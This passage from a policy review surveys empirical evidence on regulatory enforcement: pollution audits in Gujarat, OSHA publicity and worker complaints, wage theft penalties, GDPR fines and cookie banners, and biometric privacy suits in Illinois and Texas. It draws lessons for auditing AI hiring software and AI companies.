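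The size of the effect depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme values, the reduction shrank from 0.21 to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. They argue that the readings were genuine because those plants had long records of violations. They introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat readings or the higher fee. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomize its timing. Two years may be too short to tell whether plants and auditors would find ways around the new system, for instance by colluding with the colleges that did the checks.

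The same conflict of interest can arise when an employer chooses and pays the auditor of its own hiring software, or when an AI lab hires outside evaluators, much as it did for Gujarat plants under the old system. Certification and rotation rules failed to produce honest reports in Gujarat. For hiring software, the equivalent of a repeat reading would be a test by a second auditor, not chosen by the employer, of the version that applicants actually face. Under both of Gujarat's systems, plants knew when auditors would visit and could run their pollution controls harder on those days, so an AI auditor would also need some way to test without notice.

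### Why twice as many inspections changed so little

During the same period, the same regulator tested whether more government inspections would work. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiment, which covered 960 plants, including the 473 from the audit experiment. Half of the 960 were randomly selected for extra visits. Staff shortages had left the regulator far behind its own schedule, and 44% of the plants in the comparison group received less than one inspection a year. The experiment funded enough visits to bring the selected plants up to the legal minimum.

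The experiment succeeded by the measures that agencies usually publish, more than doubling both inspections and citations for breaking pollution limits. But the regulator did not find more of the extreme polluters, meaning plants at five times the limit or worse, or impose more of its costly penalties. The share of plants complying with the standards rose by four percentage points (p = 0.087), and average pollution did not fall significantly. Most of the improvement came from plants already close to the limit.

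Doubling the probability of an inspection barely raises the expected penalty if the fine for an ordinary violation is close to zero, as it was for most of these plants. The regulator closed some plants, typically for about three and a half weeks, but it largely reserved such penalties for the worst offenders. It already used its own judgment to find them, for example by following up earlier violations and responding to complaints, whereas the extra inspections went to plants at random. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an average inspection cost the plant about $1,340 in penalties and required equipment in the group with extra inspections, and $2,650 in the comparison group.

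Random inspections did work in the United States, but OSHA chose workplaces at random from a list of the most dangerous ones. The Gujarat lottery covered a much broader group of plants, so many visits went to places where the regulator would not have acted on what it found. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries with the same number of inspections by using machine learning to predict where a visit would prevent the most injuries. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented nearly as many.

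An agency that spread its inspectors evenly across all AI deployers could repeat the Gujarat result. It would report more audits and violations, but the few companies doing the most harm would carry on much as before. The audit experiment reduced pollution more, with the same regulator and penalties, because it gave the regulator believable information about the plants it was already willing to punish.

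### Letters from people with no power to punish

Inspecting a company is expensive, so Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2020) tested in Germany whether a message could change conduct without an inspection. *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* reports that, of about 1.3 million German websites scanned, 12.7% used Google Analytics, a service that records visitors' behavior, without the setting that shortens visitors' internet addresses before Google stores them. German data protection authorities regard this as a breach of the GDPR, and a German court had recently ruled against a website owner over it.

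The experiment covered 4,754 of these websites, run by 4,594 owners. The researchers randomly assigned owners to a control group or to one of 18 versions of a message. The message came by letter or email from a private citizen, a university computer science group or a university law group. Some versions described the problem as harmful to visitors' privacy, others as a breach of the GDPR, and others as a breach that could lead to a fine of up to 4% of annual turnover. Owners who hadn't fixed the problem after a month received a reminder. After two months, 56.6% of the owners contacted had fixed it, compared with 9.2% of the control group.

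The results for individual versions show roughly what each element added.

| Message | Owners who fixed the problem within two months |
|---|---|
| None | 9.2% |
| Email from computer scientists about privacy | 33.9% |
| Email from computer scientists about the law and fines | 60.7% |
| Letter from computer scientists about the law and fines | 64.6% |
| Letter from the law group about the law and fines | 76.3% |

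About a quarter of owners fixed the problem after simply being told about it. Mentioning the law and the possible fine raised that share by another 27 percentage points, more than any other change in the table. Sending a letter instead of an email made no statistically significant difference between these two groups, although letters did significantly better across the whole experiment. The margins of error are five to eight percentage points. The researchers also mistakenly sent the reminder about fines to owners who had first received a milder letter from the law group, which makes some of the other results harder to interpret but doesn't affect those in the table.

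None of the senders could fine anyone. Their messages worked by informing owners and changing what they believed about the risk. Only 12.7% of the owners who answered a later survey had known that the setting was missing, and 19.5% had not known that their website used Google Analytics. Earlier trials of security warnings had found little difference between senders. Maass and colleagues suggest that lawyers did better than computer scientists in their experiment because recipients considered whether the sender might plausibly take legal action, but they did not test this explanation directly.

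Of the owners who complied, 36% removed Google Analytics altogether instead of only changing the setting, which corresponds to withdrawing the product on the ladder of outcomes. Seven months after the study, only 3.5% of the websites that had complied were in breach again. The reduction in harm was probably small, because the researchers say the setting has a limited effect on privacy in practice. They chose it because they could detect the violation from outside, beyond dispute, and owners could fix it easily. Half of the owners who used the researchers' free checking tool and then complied did so within about two hours of their first check.

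The experiment's main limitation is that complying was so easy. Website owners gained almost nothing by leaving the setting off, so even a small perceived risk of a fine outweighed the gain. The 23.7% who ignored the most effective letter probably weren't doing so for profit. When the researchers asked owners why they had not acted, the most common answers were that they hadn't known about the problem or hadn't known how to solve it.

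### From small plants and websites to large AI companies

The five experiments randomized inspections, audit rules and warnings. None randomized criminal charges, the loss of a license or a lawsuit by someone harmed, and none tested labor complaints. Courts can't convict people at random, and a licensing board that suspended doctors at random would punish them without cause. An agency could randomly choose which suspected violations to investigate, but when prosecutions are rare, it would need a very large number of cases to learn anything. Gujarat's regulator had the power to take polluters to criminal court, but Duflo and colleagues found no case in which it did among the more than 9,000 documents they collected over five years.

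Other mechanisms still influenced the results. In the year before the Gujarat audit experiment, the regulator cut off the utilities of about 10% of the plants that filed audits, which has much the same effect as suspending a permit. The audit reform therefore shows what honest information achieves when the regulator can shut a plant down and sometimes does, but not that audits would work without that threat. The German messages also relied on a law with large fines, though the senders couldn't impose them.

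The companies in most of these experiments were also small. The Gujarat plants had less than $2 million in capital investment, and the California firms each had a single site. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an extreme polluter already deep in a dispute with the regulator faced an expected cost of about $23,000, roughly one month's profit for an average plant at a 10% margin. For the hypothetical company with $50 billion in annual revenue, a month's profit at the same margin would be about $417 million. A fine that is large for a Gujarat plant could be too small for a company of that size to notice.

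Size could also make a company more responsive. A large AI company has lawyers who read letters from regulators, and it probably knows which services run on its own website. It may therefore respond to cheap, clear demands, such as adding a missing notice or correcting a setting, at least as reliably as the German owners did. The experiments offer much less guidance about expensive demands, such as delaying a model that rivals are about to match. None of the letters required a company to give up a main source of income, and the safety inspections had no measurable effect on sales.

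The German researchers could check for a violation by loading a web page, and the engineering colleges in Gujarat could repeat a chemical measurement. But two auditors checking hiring software for bias could disagree even if both were honest. The backchecks depended on an accepted test, so regulators would need to settle on one for bias before they could pay auditors for accuracy.

Similar experiments are possible for ordinary companies that deploy AI. A city with thousands of employers using hiring software could choose employers to audit at random, then compare how the software treats applicants at audited and unaudited employers. This wouldn't work for frontier AI companies, because there are too few of them. The federal safety study needed more than 13,000 workplaces to detect an effect of about 3%, and even then its first estimate was not statistically significant.

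## Natural experiments in employment law: complaints, publicity and penalties

The federal inspection lottery did not show how companies react when they see OSHA punish a neighbor. A change in the agency's publicity policy makes it possible to test this. In May 2009, headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release about any inspection that led to at least $40,000 in fines ($45,000 in three of the ten regions). The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. Only about 1% of inspections ended in fines that large.

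*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson 2020) used OSHA's press-release cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace fined $41,000 was probably run much like one fined $39,000, but it was more likely to end up in the local paper. OSHA didn't announce the cutoff, so employers had no reason to negotiate their fines down to just below it. In the three years after a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at other workplaces in the same sector within 5 km, and a smaller effect remained over wider areas. Johnson also worked on both of the randomized studies of safety inspections.

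| Distance from the publicized workplace | Fewer violations per inspection | Fall from the usual number |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 km | 1.68 | 73% |
| Up to 10 km | 0.84 | 37% |
| Up to 25 km | 0.81 | 37% |
| Up to 50 km | 0.66 | 30% |

These estimates are imprecise because regional offices followed the rule loosely. A fine above the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only about 24 percentage points. To estimate the effect of an actual release, Johnson in effect divided the raw difference between the two groups of neighbors, 0.40 violations per inspection, by 0.24. Dividing also scales up the margin of error, so the true fall within 5 km could plausibly be anything from about a fifth of violations to nearly all of them.

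The best-known result is that one OSHA press release reduces violations as much as 210 inspections would. Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* explains the arithmetic. In the three years after a release, OSHA carries out about 311 inspections in the same industry within 50 km and finds about 30% fewer violations. An earlier study had estimated that an inspection reduces later violations at the same workplace by up to 48%. These rounded numbers give 311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48, or about 194 inspections. The estimate depends heavily on the radius, since Johnson's 2017 draft counted only neighbors within 5 km and estimated 40. Press releases cannot replace inspections, because they announce fines that result from inspections.

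Several checks in the draft support the main finding. Workplaces in other sectors didn't improve at any distance. Before 2009, only the New England and Southeast offices used a $40,000 cutoff, and neighbors improved after fines above $40,000 only in those regions. Serious accidents also became rarer near workplaces with fines just above the cutoff, where OSHA opened 47% fewer inspections because of a death or several hospitalizations. The publicized workplaces also seem to have improved, but that estimate rests on a few hundred later inspections, and chance could explain it once Johnson leaves out inspections that followed a complaint, referral or accident.

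Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA from 2006 to 2008, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety to credit a press release with improving it. The cutoff design largely deals with this problem, because those other things should be the same just above and just below $40,000. His other criticism, that an employer with a hundred small violations would never appear in a release, still stands.

### Why publicity worked only where unions were strong

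The improvement was confined to areas with strong unions, though a workplace didn't need a union of its own to improve. Johnson sorted counties by the share of earlier inspections that were at unionized workplaces. In counties above the median, a press release led to 1.77 fewer violations at workplaces within 10 km, compared with the usual 2.37 violations. In counties below it, the estimate was almost exactly zero. He found much the same result when he compared states with and without right-to-work laws, which weaken unions by letting workers decline to pay dues even if a union contract covers them.

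A press release puts little pressure on an employer unless somebody can act on it. Johnson argues that workers who read about a dangerous plant may ask whether their own is any safer, and then quit, demand more pay or insist on repairs. Strong unions make those demands harder to refuse, and an employer without a union may fix hazards to avoid getting one.

Managers in weak-union areas could read the same kind of news, but their workplaces didn't improve, which counts against the explanation that managers simply learned from the releases that OSHA was serious. Johnson also checked whether neighbors fixed only the kinds of violation that the release had described. Those violations and all others each fell by 0.22 per inspection, which suggests that managers weren't simply copying a list. The described violations were less common to begin with, though, so they fell more in proportion (25% against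 15%), and some learning probably took place.

In *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) surveyed retail and food workers and found that unionization was associated with an eightfold higher rate of complaints to government. Together with Johnson's study, this suggests that publicity and complaints reinforce each other, since workers learn from the press release what is illegal and a union gives them a safer way to report it. This link is an inference, because Johnson didn't measure complaints. States with weak unions also tend to have other laws that favor employers, and when he split the accident figures by union strength, neither comparison was significant at the usual 5% level.

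### Who complains and who doesn't

Complaints can direct inspectors to the right places only if the worst-treated workers complain most, and for wages they don't seem to. In 2004, complaints started 78% of the Labor Department's wage inspections. Weil and Pyles (2005) compared the industries that produced the most overtime complaints with those that had the most estimated violations. *Deterring "Wage Theft"* (Galvin 2016) reports that only one industry, car repair, was in the top ten of both lists, and only three were in the top twenty of both. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* reports a similar mismatch for wage and safety law together, with actual conditions explaining only a small part of the variation in complaints.

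The survey by Weil and colleagues shows how few violations reach an agency. Of every 1,000 retail and food workers, about 380 had experienced a violation. Roughly 100 of those complained, mostly to their own managers, and about five went to a state or federal agency. Complaints to managers may solve some problems, but they do not appear in official statistics. The researchers attribute much of the gap to fear of retaliation. More than 22% of American workers say this fear would stop them from reporting unsafe conditions, according to The Regulatory Review's *Reforming Occupational Enforcement* (2024).

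Safety complaints are better targeted, at least on average. Grittner and Johnson (2020), in *Complaint-Driven Enforcement of Labor Regulations*, found that when an industry in a county had more serious injuries, its workers there tended to file more complaints the next year. But workplaces with a larger share of Hispanic workers had more injuries and fewer complaints. Many Hispanic workers lack legal status or live with someone who does, so any contact with the government can look dangerous to them.

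In July 2005, immigration agents in Goldsboro, North Carolina, posed as OSHA officials, called construction workers to a compulsory safety meeting and arrested those without papers. Complaints to OSHA from North Carolina workplaces with many Hispanic workers then dropped substantially, while complaints from other workplaces in the state barely changed.

### What employers did when workers stopped complaining

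Between 2008 and 2013, US counties joined Secure Communities, a program that required local authorities to share the fingerprints of people they arrested with federal immigration officials. In *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide*, Grittner and Johnson (2021) used the counties' different joining dates to study how workplace safety changes when workers become afraid to complain. They compared industries with many and few Hispanic workers, before and after each county joined.

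In the 2020 draft, complaints fell by an estimated 18% to 32% and serious injuries rose by an estimated 16% to 30% in an all-Hispanic workforce relative to one with no Hispanic workers. The ranges depend on whether the sample included smaller industries. No industry in any county was entirely Hispanic, so a comparison of actual workforces gives a better idea of the real effect. In the fifth of cases with the highest Hispanic share, where about a third of workers were Hispanic, complaints fell by 9% to 14% and injuries rose by 4% to 7% relative to the rest.

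The program made workers less likely to complain to OSHA but left the agency's fines and legal powers unchanged, and employers apparently responded by spending less on safety. Inspectors also found more violations at workplaces with many Hispanic workers. Worksafe (2025), a California safety group, reports that minimum-wage violations rose too, citing the final version of the study. In Becker's terms, the probability of a sanction fell and some companies adjusted. This is the best evidence that labor complaints change conduct, because it captures employers who had behaved better to avoid complaints before anyone made one.

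The injury estimates are limited because they count only inspections that followed a serious accident, which are rare, and because part of the gap came from a 5% fall in such inspections where there were no Hispanic workers. Grittner and Johnson suggest that the program reduced employment in risky work, which would explain the fall. Subtracting the fall from the gap in the larger sample leaves a rise of about 11% at an all-Hispanic workplace. They also found no effect on complaints or injuries where workers had a union, which is hard to explain if something other than fear of complaining caused the effects elsewhere.

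A vineyard worker described the same fear to the Los Angeles Times (2025) after Border Patrol agents made dozens of arrests around Bakersfield. If employers threatened workers with immigration enforcement, the worker said, "Obviously, nobody would report anything."

Two studies found that workplace injuries fell when states protected people from reprisal, even though the laws added no inspectors and raised no safety fines. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, studied states whose courts or legislatures stopped employers from firing workers for whistleblowing or for claiming injury compensation. Injuries fell substantially, and the researchers credit these protections with 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994. Bozos and colleagues, in *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, compared sites of the same firm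 in states with and without laws against lawsuits that companies bring to silence critics. Injuries fell where the law protected speech, and fell more where the law was stronger.

### Do higher penalties make employers pay the minimum wage?

For decades, economists who studied the minimum wage concluded that penalties hardly mattered, because almost no employers were caught. Galvin puts the chance of a federal wage investigation at about 0.5% for a given employer in 2012. An employer that underpays its staff by $1,000 and owes three times that amount if caught is deterred only if the chance of paying is above one in three. At the 2012 investigation rate, even triple damages should therefore fail to deter underpayment.

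Galvin tested this on twelve states that passed wage theft laws between 2006 and 2013. Complaint records would have missed most violations, so he estimated violations from a large household survey. He divided each worker's weekly pay by hours worked and compared the result with the state minimum wage. By this measure, 16.9% of low-wage workers earned less than the minimum in 2013, and they lost an average of 23% of their income. People misremember their pay and hours, so these figures are uncertain, but those errors probably didn't change when a state changed its law.

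He compared the change in violations in the twelve states with the change in states that left their laws alone:

| Type of law | States | Effect on minimum-wage violations |
|---|---|---|
| Triple damages | Arizona, Massachusetts, New Mexico, Ohio, Rhode Island | Clear fall |
| Higher civil or criminal penalties | Iowa, New York, Texas | About half as large a fall, not statistically significant |
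| Quicker process for small claims | Illinois, Maryland | None detectable |
| Penalties for not paying after losing a case | California, Washington | None detectable |

Some rows cover only two or three states, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result for triple damages is more robust, as it hardly changed when Galvin limited the comparison to states similar to those that passed the reforms. Worker groups had campaigned for many of these laws, and the publicity alone might have frightened employers, but the same kind of campaign preceded laws that had no detectable effect. Triple damages may make a case more likely as well as more costly, because a claim worth three times as much is more attractive to a lawyer.

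Ohio's experience suggests that a penalty's effect depends on whether officials use it. The state's triple damages took effect in January 2007, and violations fell. Thirteen months later, under pressure from business, the governor ordered state agencies to waive penalties, where appropriate, for first-time or isolated paperwork and procedural violations. Violations rose to roughly their old level, although the constitutional amendment that had created the damages was still in force. The reversal overlapped with a recession, and this is only one state, but the pattern is consistent with employers responding more to what officials do than to the statute.

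Winning a case doesn't guarantee payment either. Galvin cites a study finding that only 17% of California workers who won wage judgments from the state between 2008 and 2011 recovered anything. Illinois employers ignored the labor department's findings about 40% of the time. An employer that expects to get away with not paying has little reason to fear penalties that multiply what it owes, much like the judgment-proof companies in Shavell's theory.

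Researchers have hardly measured the effect of criminal penalties. New York's 2011 law raised the maximum sentence to a year in prison. Texas closed a loophole that had let employers avoid a theft charge by paying part of what they owed. Iowa increased its civil penalties for intentional violations. Galvin's estimate combines all three, so it can't isolate the effect of the threat of prosecution. Business groups seem to care about that threat. Colorado's leading business associations blocked a 2013 bill that would have made wage violations a crime, then supported a version the next year that kept the small-claims process and dropped the criminal penalties.

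### Workers who sue on the state's behalf

*A Shrinking Toolbox* (Koonse and Longiaru) describes how California's Private Attorneys General Act of 2003 lets a single worker sue on the state's behalf over violations affecting employees across a whole company. In theory, a shortage of state inspectors would then no longer limit enforcement.

Nobody appears to have measured whether employers treat workers better as a result. The available figures are about money. A report backed by the foundation of CABIA, a business group, puts the average cost to an employer at $1,232,000 for a case under the Act that goes to court and $504,000 for one the state agency decides. Lawyers receive more than $405,000 per court case. These sums would worry most employers, but they don't show how many changed their payroll practices.

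Galvin noted that California had more minimum-wage violations than the average state before its 2012 reform, when the Act had been in force for years. That doesn't prove the Act failed, since he also found more violations in states with higher minimum wages. In 2024 the legislature capped penalties for employers that take reasonable steps to comply. CalChamber's *PAGA Reform 2024* (2025) cites four law firms, all representing employers, that report a surge in compliance work since then. The surge may be real, but the reports are lawyers' impressions of their clients' efforts, and a new handbook would count as compliance work as much as a corrected wage would. Comparing pay in California and its neighbors before and after the cap would be more informative.

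### When nobody knows there is anything to report

The workers in these studies could usually tell that something was wrong. A dishwasher, for example, can detect underpayment by dividing a week's pay by the hours worked. But a rejected job applicant often doesn't know that software was involved, and the employer and its supplier hold the records that would reveal any bias.

Applicants also lack most of what helped workers elsewhere, since they rarely have a union at the company that rejected them or colleagues whose treatment they can compare with their own. If only 1.4% of workers with a wage violation go to an agency, the share for a violation that people can't see is presumably much lower. A regulator therefore shouldn't take a lack of complaints as a sign of compliance, just as it shouldn't at workplaces with many Hispanic workers. Laws that make employers disclose their hiring software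 deal with only part of the problem, because an applicant who knows that software was involved still doesn't know whether it was unfair.

People who already work under an algorithm are in a better position to challenge its decisions. If software sets a warehouse worker's shifts, the worker can see the schedule, compare it with colleagues' schedules and take the matter to a union if there is one. The employment evidence should therefore apply fairly well to these workers, including the finding that protection from dismissal matters as much as the right to complain.

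Publicity could still work against biased hiring software if an agency or outside tester finds the violation first. Applicants would have little leverage even then, but the software's business customers would have plenty. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy describes a flavoring manufacturer that lost Starbucks as a customer one week after an OSHA press release about its safety violations. A software supplier might fear losing a major customer more than a fine, especially if its customers could be sued over the same tool. Engineers who build AI systems can see much more than applicants can, so a law protecting them from dismissal would remove more of what keeps them quiet.

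## Observational studies in privacy law: regulators' fines and private suits

Website visitors cannot see where their data goes, just as job applicants cannot see the software that rejected them. But researchers can load a page in a browser and record which other companies it contacts, and public archives keep old copies of pages. This lets them measure what thousands of companies did before and after a privacy rule took effect.

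### Websites before and after the GDPR

European regulators could enforce the GDPR from 25 May 2018, mainly through investigations that end in orders or fines. By that date, 84.5% of websites had a privacy policy and 62.1% displayed a cookie notice, 16% more than in January, according to *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (2018). However, *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023) cites a study of third-party tracking in which only 4% of companies had a sufficient lawful basis for what they did.

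Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, measured conduct rather than documents. They followed more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018 and counted the outside vendors, such as advertising networks and visitor-counting services, that each home page contacted. The average fell about 15% within a week of the deadline, from 14.5 vendors to 12.4, mostly in the first few days. It was back to its starting level by the end of the year. Only advertising vendors, which regulators had criticized most, remained clearly less common, by about 6%.

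No regulator had yet fined a website over these practices. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg speculate that websites first braced for enforcement and then relaxed when none came. Another possible cause is ordinary growth, since vendor use had risen about 6% in the year before the deadline. The study can't separate the two explanations because it has no comparison group.

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024) compared publishers subject to the GDPR with publishers that were not, following 294 in total for 32 months. Trackers, the scripts that record what visitors do, became more common overall. But they increased 14.8% less at EU publishers, which ended up with about four fewer trackers each (Miller, 2025, *Did EU Data Laws Really Rein in Online Tracking?*). About two of the four were trackers that collect and share personally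 identifiable information, which the GDPR targets. Advertising trackers declined only slightly.

The real effect may be larger than this comparison suggests, because the comparison group may also have improved in response to the law. Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, in *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, followed more than 110,000 websites and found that even those with audiences outside the EU cut their connections to vendors after the GDPR.

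The size of the possible fine seems to have influenced which websites reacted most. Websites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as those with mostly European visitors. The most serious GDPR fines can reach 4% of worldwide turnover, so a mainly American website that kept its vendors risked a fine based on all its revenue to protect income from a few Europeans. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg offer this explanation tentatively, but it fits Becker's condition, which predicts more compliance when the penalty is the same and the gain from breaking the law is smaller.

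Websites that cut vendors also tended to keep the biggest ones. When a site dropped either Google's advertising vendor or a competitor's, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time. The vendor market became 17% more concentrated in the first week.

### Whether fines or strict regulators made a difference

National regulators enforce the GDPR, and some are much more active than others, but this made little difference in 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg rated each country's regulator using an old survey of companies, and found that websites in stricter countries restored slightly fewer vendors but had also removed fewer. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) compared countries whose regulators acted in 2018 with those that waited. It measured how much people used websites, not how websites treated data. Usage fell in both groups and the drops converged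 after 18 months, though the researchers decline to interpret the comparison causally.

The effect of individual fines is easier to see. Miller reports that trackers became less common after France fined Google €50 million in 2019, but then rebounded.

Cookie banners provide a longer record. *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026) used archived pages to follow 11,364 websites in 30 countries from 2018 to 2024. The researchers looked for a button to reject tracking, which the law requires to be as easy to use as the button to accept it. Among websites that had a banner throughout, the share with a reject option rose from 2.9% to 30.7%. Their software missed nearly half of the banners that a manual check found, so the trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

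The French regulator CNIL published a recommendation on cookies in January 2020 and gave companies until March 2021 to comply. The number of websites with reject buttons did not jump after either date. At the end of December 2021, CNIL fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. By March 2022, 16% more French websites offered a reject option, and by September another 22% did. Google changed its banner across the EU. CNIL could act without waiting for the Irish regulator, which leads most GDPR cases against large US companies, because the cookie rules come from a separate EU directive that each country enforces itself.

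The French sequence is the best evidence in this literature that a fine on two companies can change what thousands of others do. Its weaknesses are that one of the researchers works for CNIL and that reject buttons were spreading elsewhere at the same time. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found, however, that websites dropped vendors around the March 2021 deadline, before the fines. Companies may have prepared for enforcement by removing some trackers without changing the banners that got them consent.

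Comparisons between countries are less clear.

| Country | Cookie cases | Recorded fines | Banners with a reject option, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | 15 | None | 60.6% |
| Spain | 74 | €37.0 million | 43.2% |
| Slovakia | None | None | 42.7% |
| France | 43 | €645.3 million | 42.0% |
| Poland | 2 | €40,000 | 20.3% |
| Lithuania | None | None | 14.1% |

Across countries, the share of banners that offered a choice had a correlation of 0.42 with the number of cases and 0.62 with published guidance (1 would be a perfect correlation). This is weak evidence that explaining the rule works better than punishing violations, because guidance without fines changed little in France, and countries that care about privacy probably have both active regulators and more careful websites. Slovakia did as well as France with no recorded cases. Dimova and colleagues attribute this to spillover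 from enforcement elsewhere, which is plausible because many websites use the same third-party services. If so, counting a country's own cases misses part of the deterrence.

Complaints also led websites to change their banners. In May 2021 the Austrian privacy group noyb targeted 500 websites that used the same banner supplier, OneTrust, and contacted the owners before it filed formal complaints. By August, 42% had fixed their banners, a little below the result of the German notification letters. Dimova and colleagues examined 18 companies that provide ready-made banners and found that these suppliers neither forced customers to comply nor reacted much to enforcement, which normally targets the website owner.

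*Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025) found that most websites comply quickly once a ruling names a specific design as illegal. But some companies have gotten around the reject button with "cookie paywalls", which make visitors choose between accepting tracking and paying. The study found these on 6.3% of EU websites, compared with 0.7% in the first study of them. On the ladder of outcomes, a reject button is a changed feature, but it reduces harm only if people can use it without losing something else.

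### Fines imposed and fines collected

European regulators imposed about €7.1 billion in GDPR fines between May 2018 and January 2026, including about €1.2 billion in 2025. The total comes from DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026), as cited in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Ireland, where many US technology companies have their European headquarters, imposed €4.04 billion of the total.

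Ireland's Data Protection Commission publishes the status of every fine, and by April 2026 it had collected about €20 million, or 0.5% of the total. One payment of €17 million from Meta made up most of that, and much of the rest came from banks, universities and public bodies. Every fine above €17 million was still under appeal. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) reports that the regulator had collected €125,000 of the more than €530 million in fines it imposed in 2025.

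The companies don't have to pay yet, because under Irish law a fine isn't owed until a court confirms it, and the regulator can't collect while an appeal is pending. WhatsApp was fined €225 million in August 2021. For a company that earns 8% a year on its money, postponing that payment by five years reduces its present value to about €153 million, unless a court adds interest. An appeal also gives the company a chance of paying nothing.

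In 2021, for example, Luxembourg's regulator, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million over targeted advertising, then the largest GDPR fine. Reuters' *Win for Amazon as Luxembourg court scraps record $854 million privacy fine* (2026) reported that a court annulled the fine in March 2026 and sent the case back. The judges agreed that Amazon had broken the law, but found that the regulator had not examined whether it did so intentionally or negligently, or considered the full range of other corrective measures.

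The regulator's original decision also ordered Amazon to change how it processed data, and the CNPD (2026) says that the order secured compliance. If the regulator's account of its own success is right, the order changed Amazon's conduct while the fine brought in nothing. Researchers who measure enforcement only by the amount of fines would miss that effect, and would credit an unpaid Irish fine with deterrence it may not have.

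### The same rule with different enforcers

Illinois and Texas laws on biometric data (measurements of the body such as fingerprints and face shapes) allow a comparison between private and public enforcement. Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act in 2008, and Texas passed a similar law in 2009. Both require companies to tell people and get their consent before collecting the data, though only Illinois requires the consent in writing. Illinois lets the people affected sue, while in Texas only the attorney general can.

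| | Illinois | Texas | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law passed | 2008 | 2009 | 2017 |
| Who can sue | Anyone whose rights a company violated | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Cases | 909 in federal court from 2015 to August 2024, and more in state courts | First suit in 2022 | None of similar size |
| Largest settlements | Facebook $650 million, Google $100 million, TikTok $92 million, BNSF Railway $75 million | Meta $1.4 billion, Google $1.375 billion | None of similar size |

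Washington adds little to the comparison. Its law excludes data generated from photographs, so it probably did not cover Facebook's photo tagging. Since 2024, a separate health-privacy law has also let individuals there sue over some biometric data.

Illinois's law was rarely used until 2015. In January 2019, in a case about a 14-year-old's fingerprint scan at a Six Flags amusement park, the state's supreme court ruled that people could sue even if the violation caused them no further harm. *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that federal cases rose from 12 in 2018 to 173 in 2020. Workers brought 58% of the cases in its sample, mostly about time clocks that scan a finger.

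Texas's law allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, much more than Illinois's, but the attorney general did not enforce it for many years (ZwillGen, *Don't Mess With Texas*, 2024). By Becker's condition, an unenforced $25,000 penalty deters companies less than a $1,000 award that any law firm can seek.

### Facebook's face recognition

Facebook was subject to both laws. In 2011 it introduced Tag Suggestions, which recognized faces in users' photos and suggested names. Illinois users sued, and in 2020 the company agreed to pay $650 million (Hunton, *Meta Settles Texas Biometric Data Lawsuit for Record $1.4 Billion*). A judge approved the settlement in 2021 (ABC News, *Meta agrees to $1.4B settlement with Texas in privacy lawsuit*). Later that year Facebook closed the system and, by its own account, deleted the face data of more than a billion people.

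Texas did not sue until 2022, when the feature no longer existed. The company, by then renamed Meta, settled for $1.4 billion in 2024. The Texas Attorney General described this as the first settlement under the Texas law. The two payments were similar per resident, at roughly $50 in Illinois and $45 in Texas. Each equaled about three days of the company's revenue in the year it settled.

The order of events suggests that private suits caused the shutdown but doesn't prove it. The company said that it closed the system because of public concern about face recognition and unclear rules. It was also under a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, that restricted new uses of face data. Losing three days' revenue to the suits could have been enough to change the decision because photo tagging earned Facebook little directly. Meta has fought much larger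 European fines over data transfers and advertising, which are more central to its business.

Google's 2025 settlement with Texas followed a similar pattern. It covered location tracking and private browsing as well as face and voice data, so the biometric share of the $1.375 billion is unknown. Google said the claims concerned "product policies we have long since changed", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google to Pay Texas $1.4 Billion to End Privacy Cases* (2025).

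The Texas cases may have more effect on future products. The Texas Tribune (2024) reports that Meta must now notify the attorney general of new activities that may fall under the state's biometric laws. If Texas objects, the two sides have 60 days to try to resolve the dispute. This obligation resembles a weak permit requirement, since the state can see a feature before it spreads but has no clear power to refuse it.

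Some companies withheld products or features in certain states and offered them in others. In 2018 Google left Illinois and Texas out when it offered a feature in its Arts & Culture app that matches a selfie to a painting. Sony did not sell its robot dog Aibo, which recognizes faces, in Illinois. In May 2022, three months after Texas sued, Meta switched off some face filters on Instagram and Facebook in Texas and Illinois. These decisions are better evidence than the settlements, because the same company treated the same product differently depending on the law. They also complicate the case for private suits, since Google withheld its feature in Texas four years before the state enforced its law. A remote legal risk may be enough to make a company withhold a feature that earns almost nothing.

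### The arithmetic of statutory damages

Someone who sues over a stolen fingerprint would struggle to prove what it was worth. Illinois avoids this problem by letting courts award fixed statutory damages without proof of loss. These are $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, or the actual damages if those are higher. Plaintiffs can also recover their lawyers' fees.

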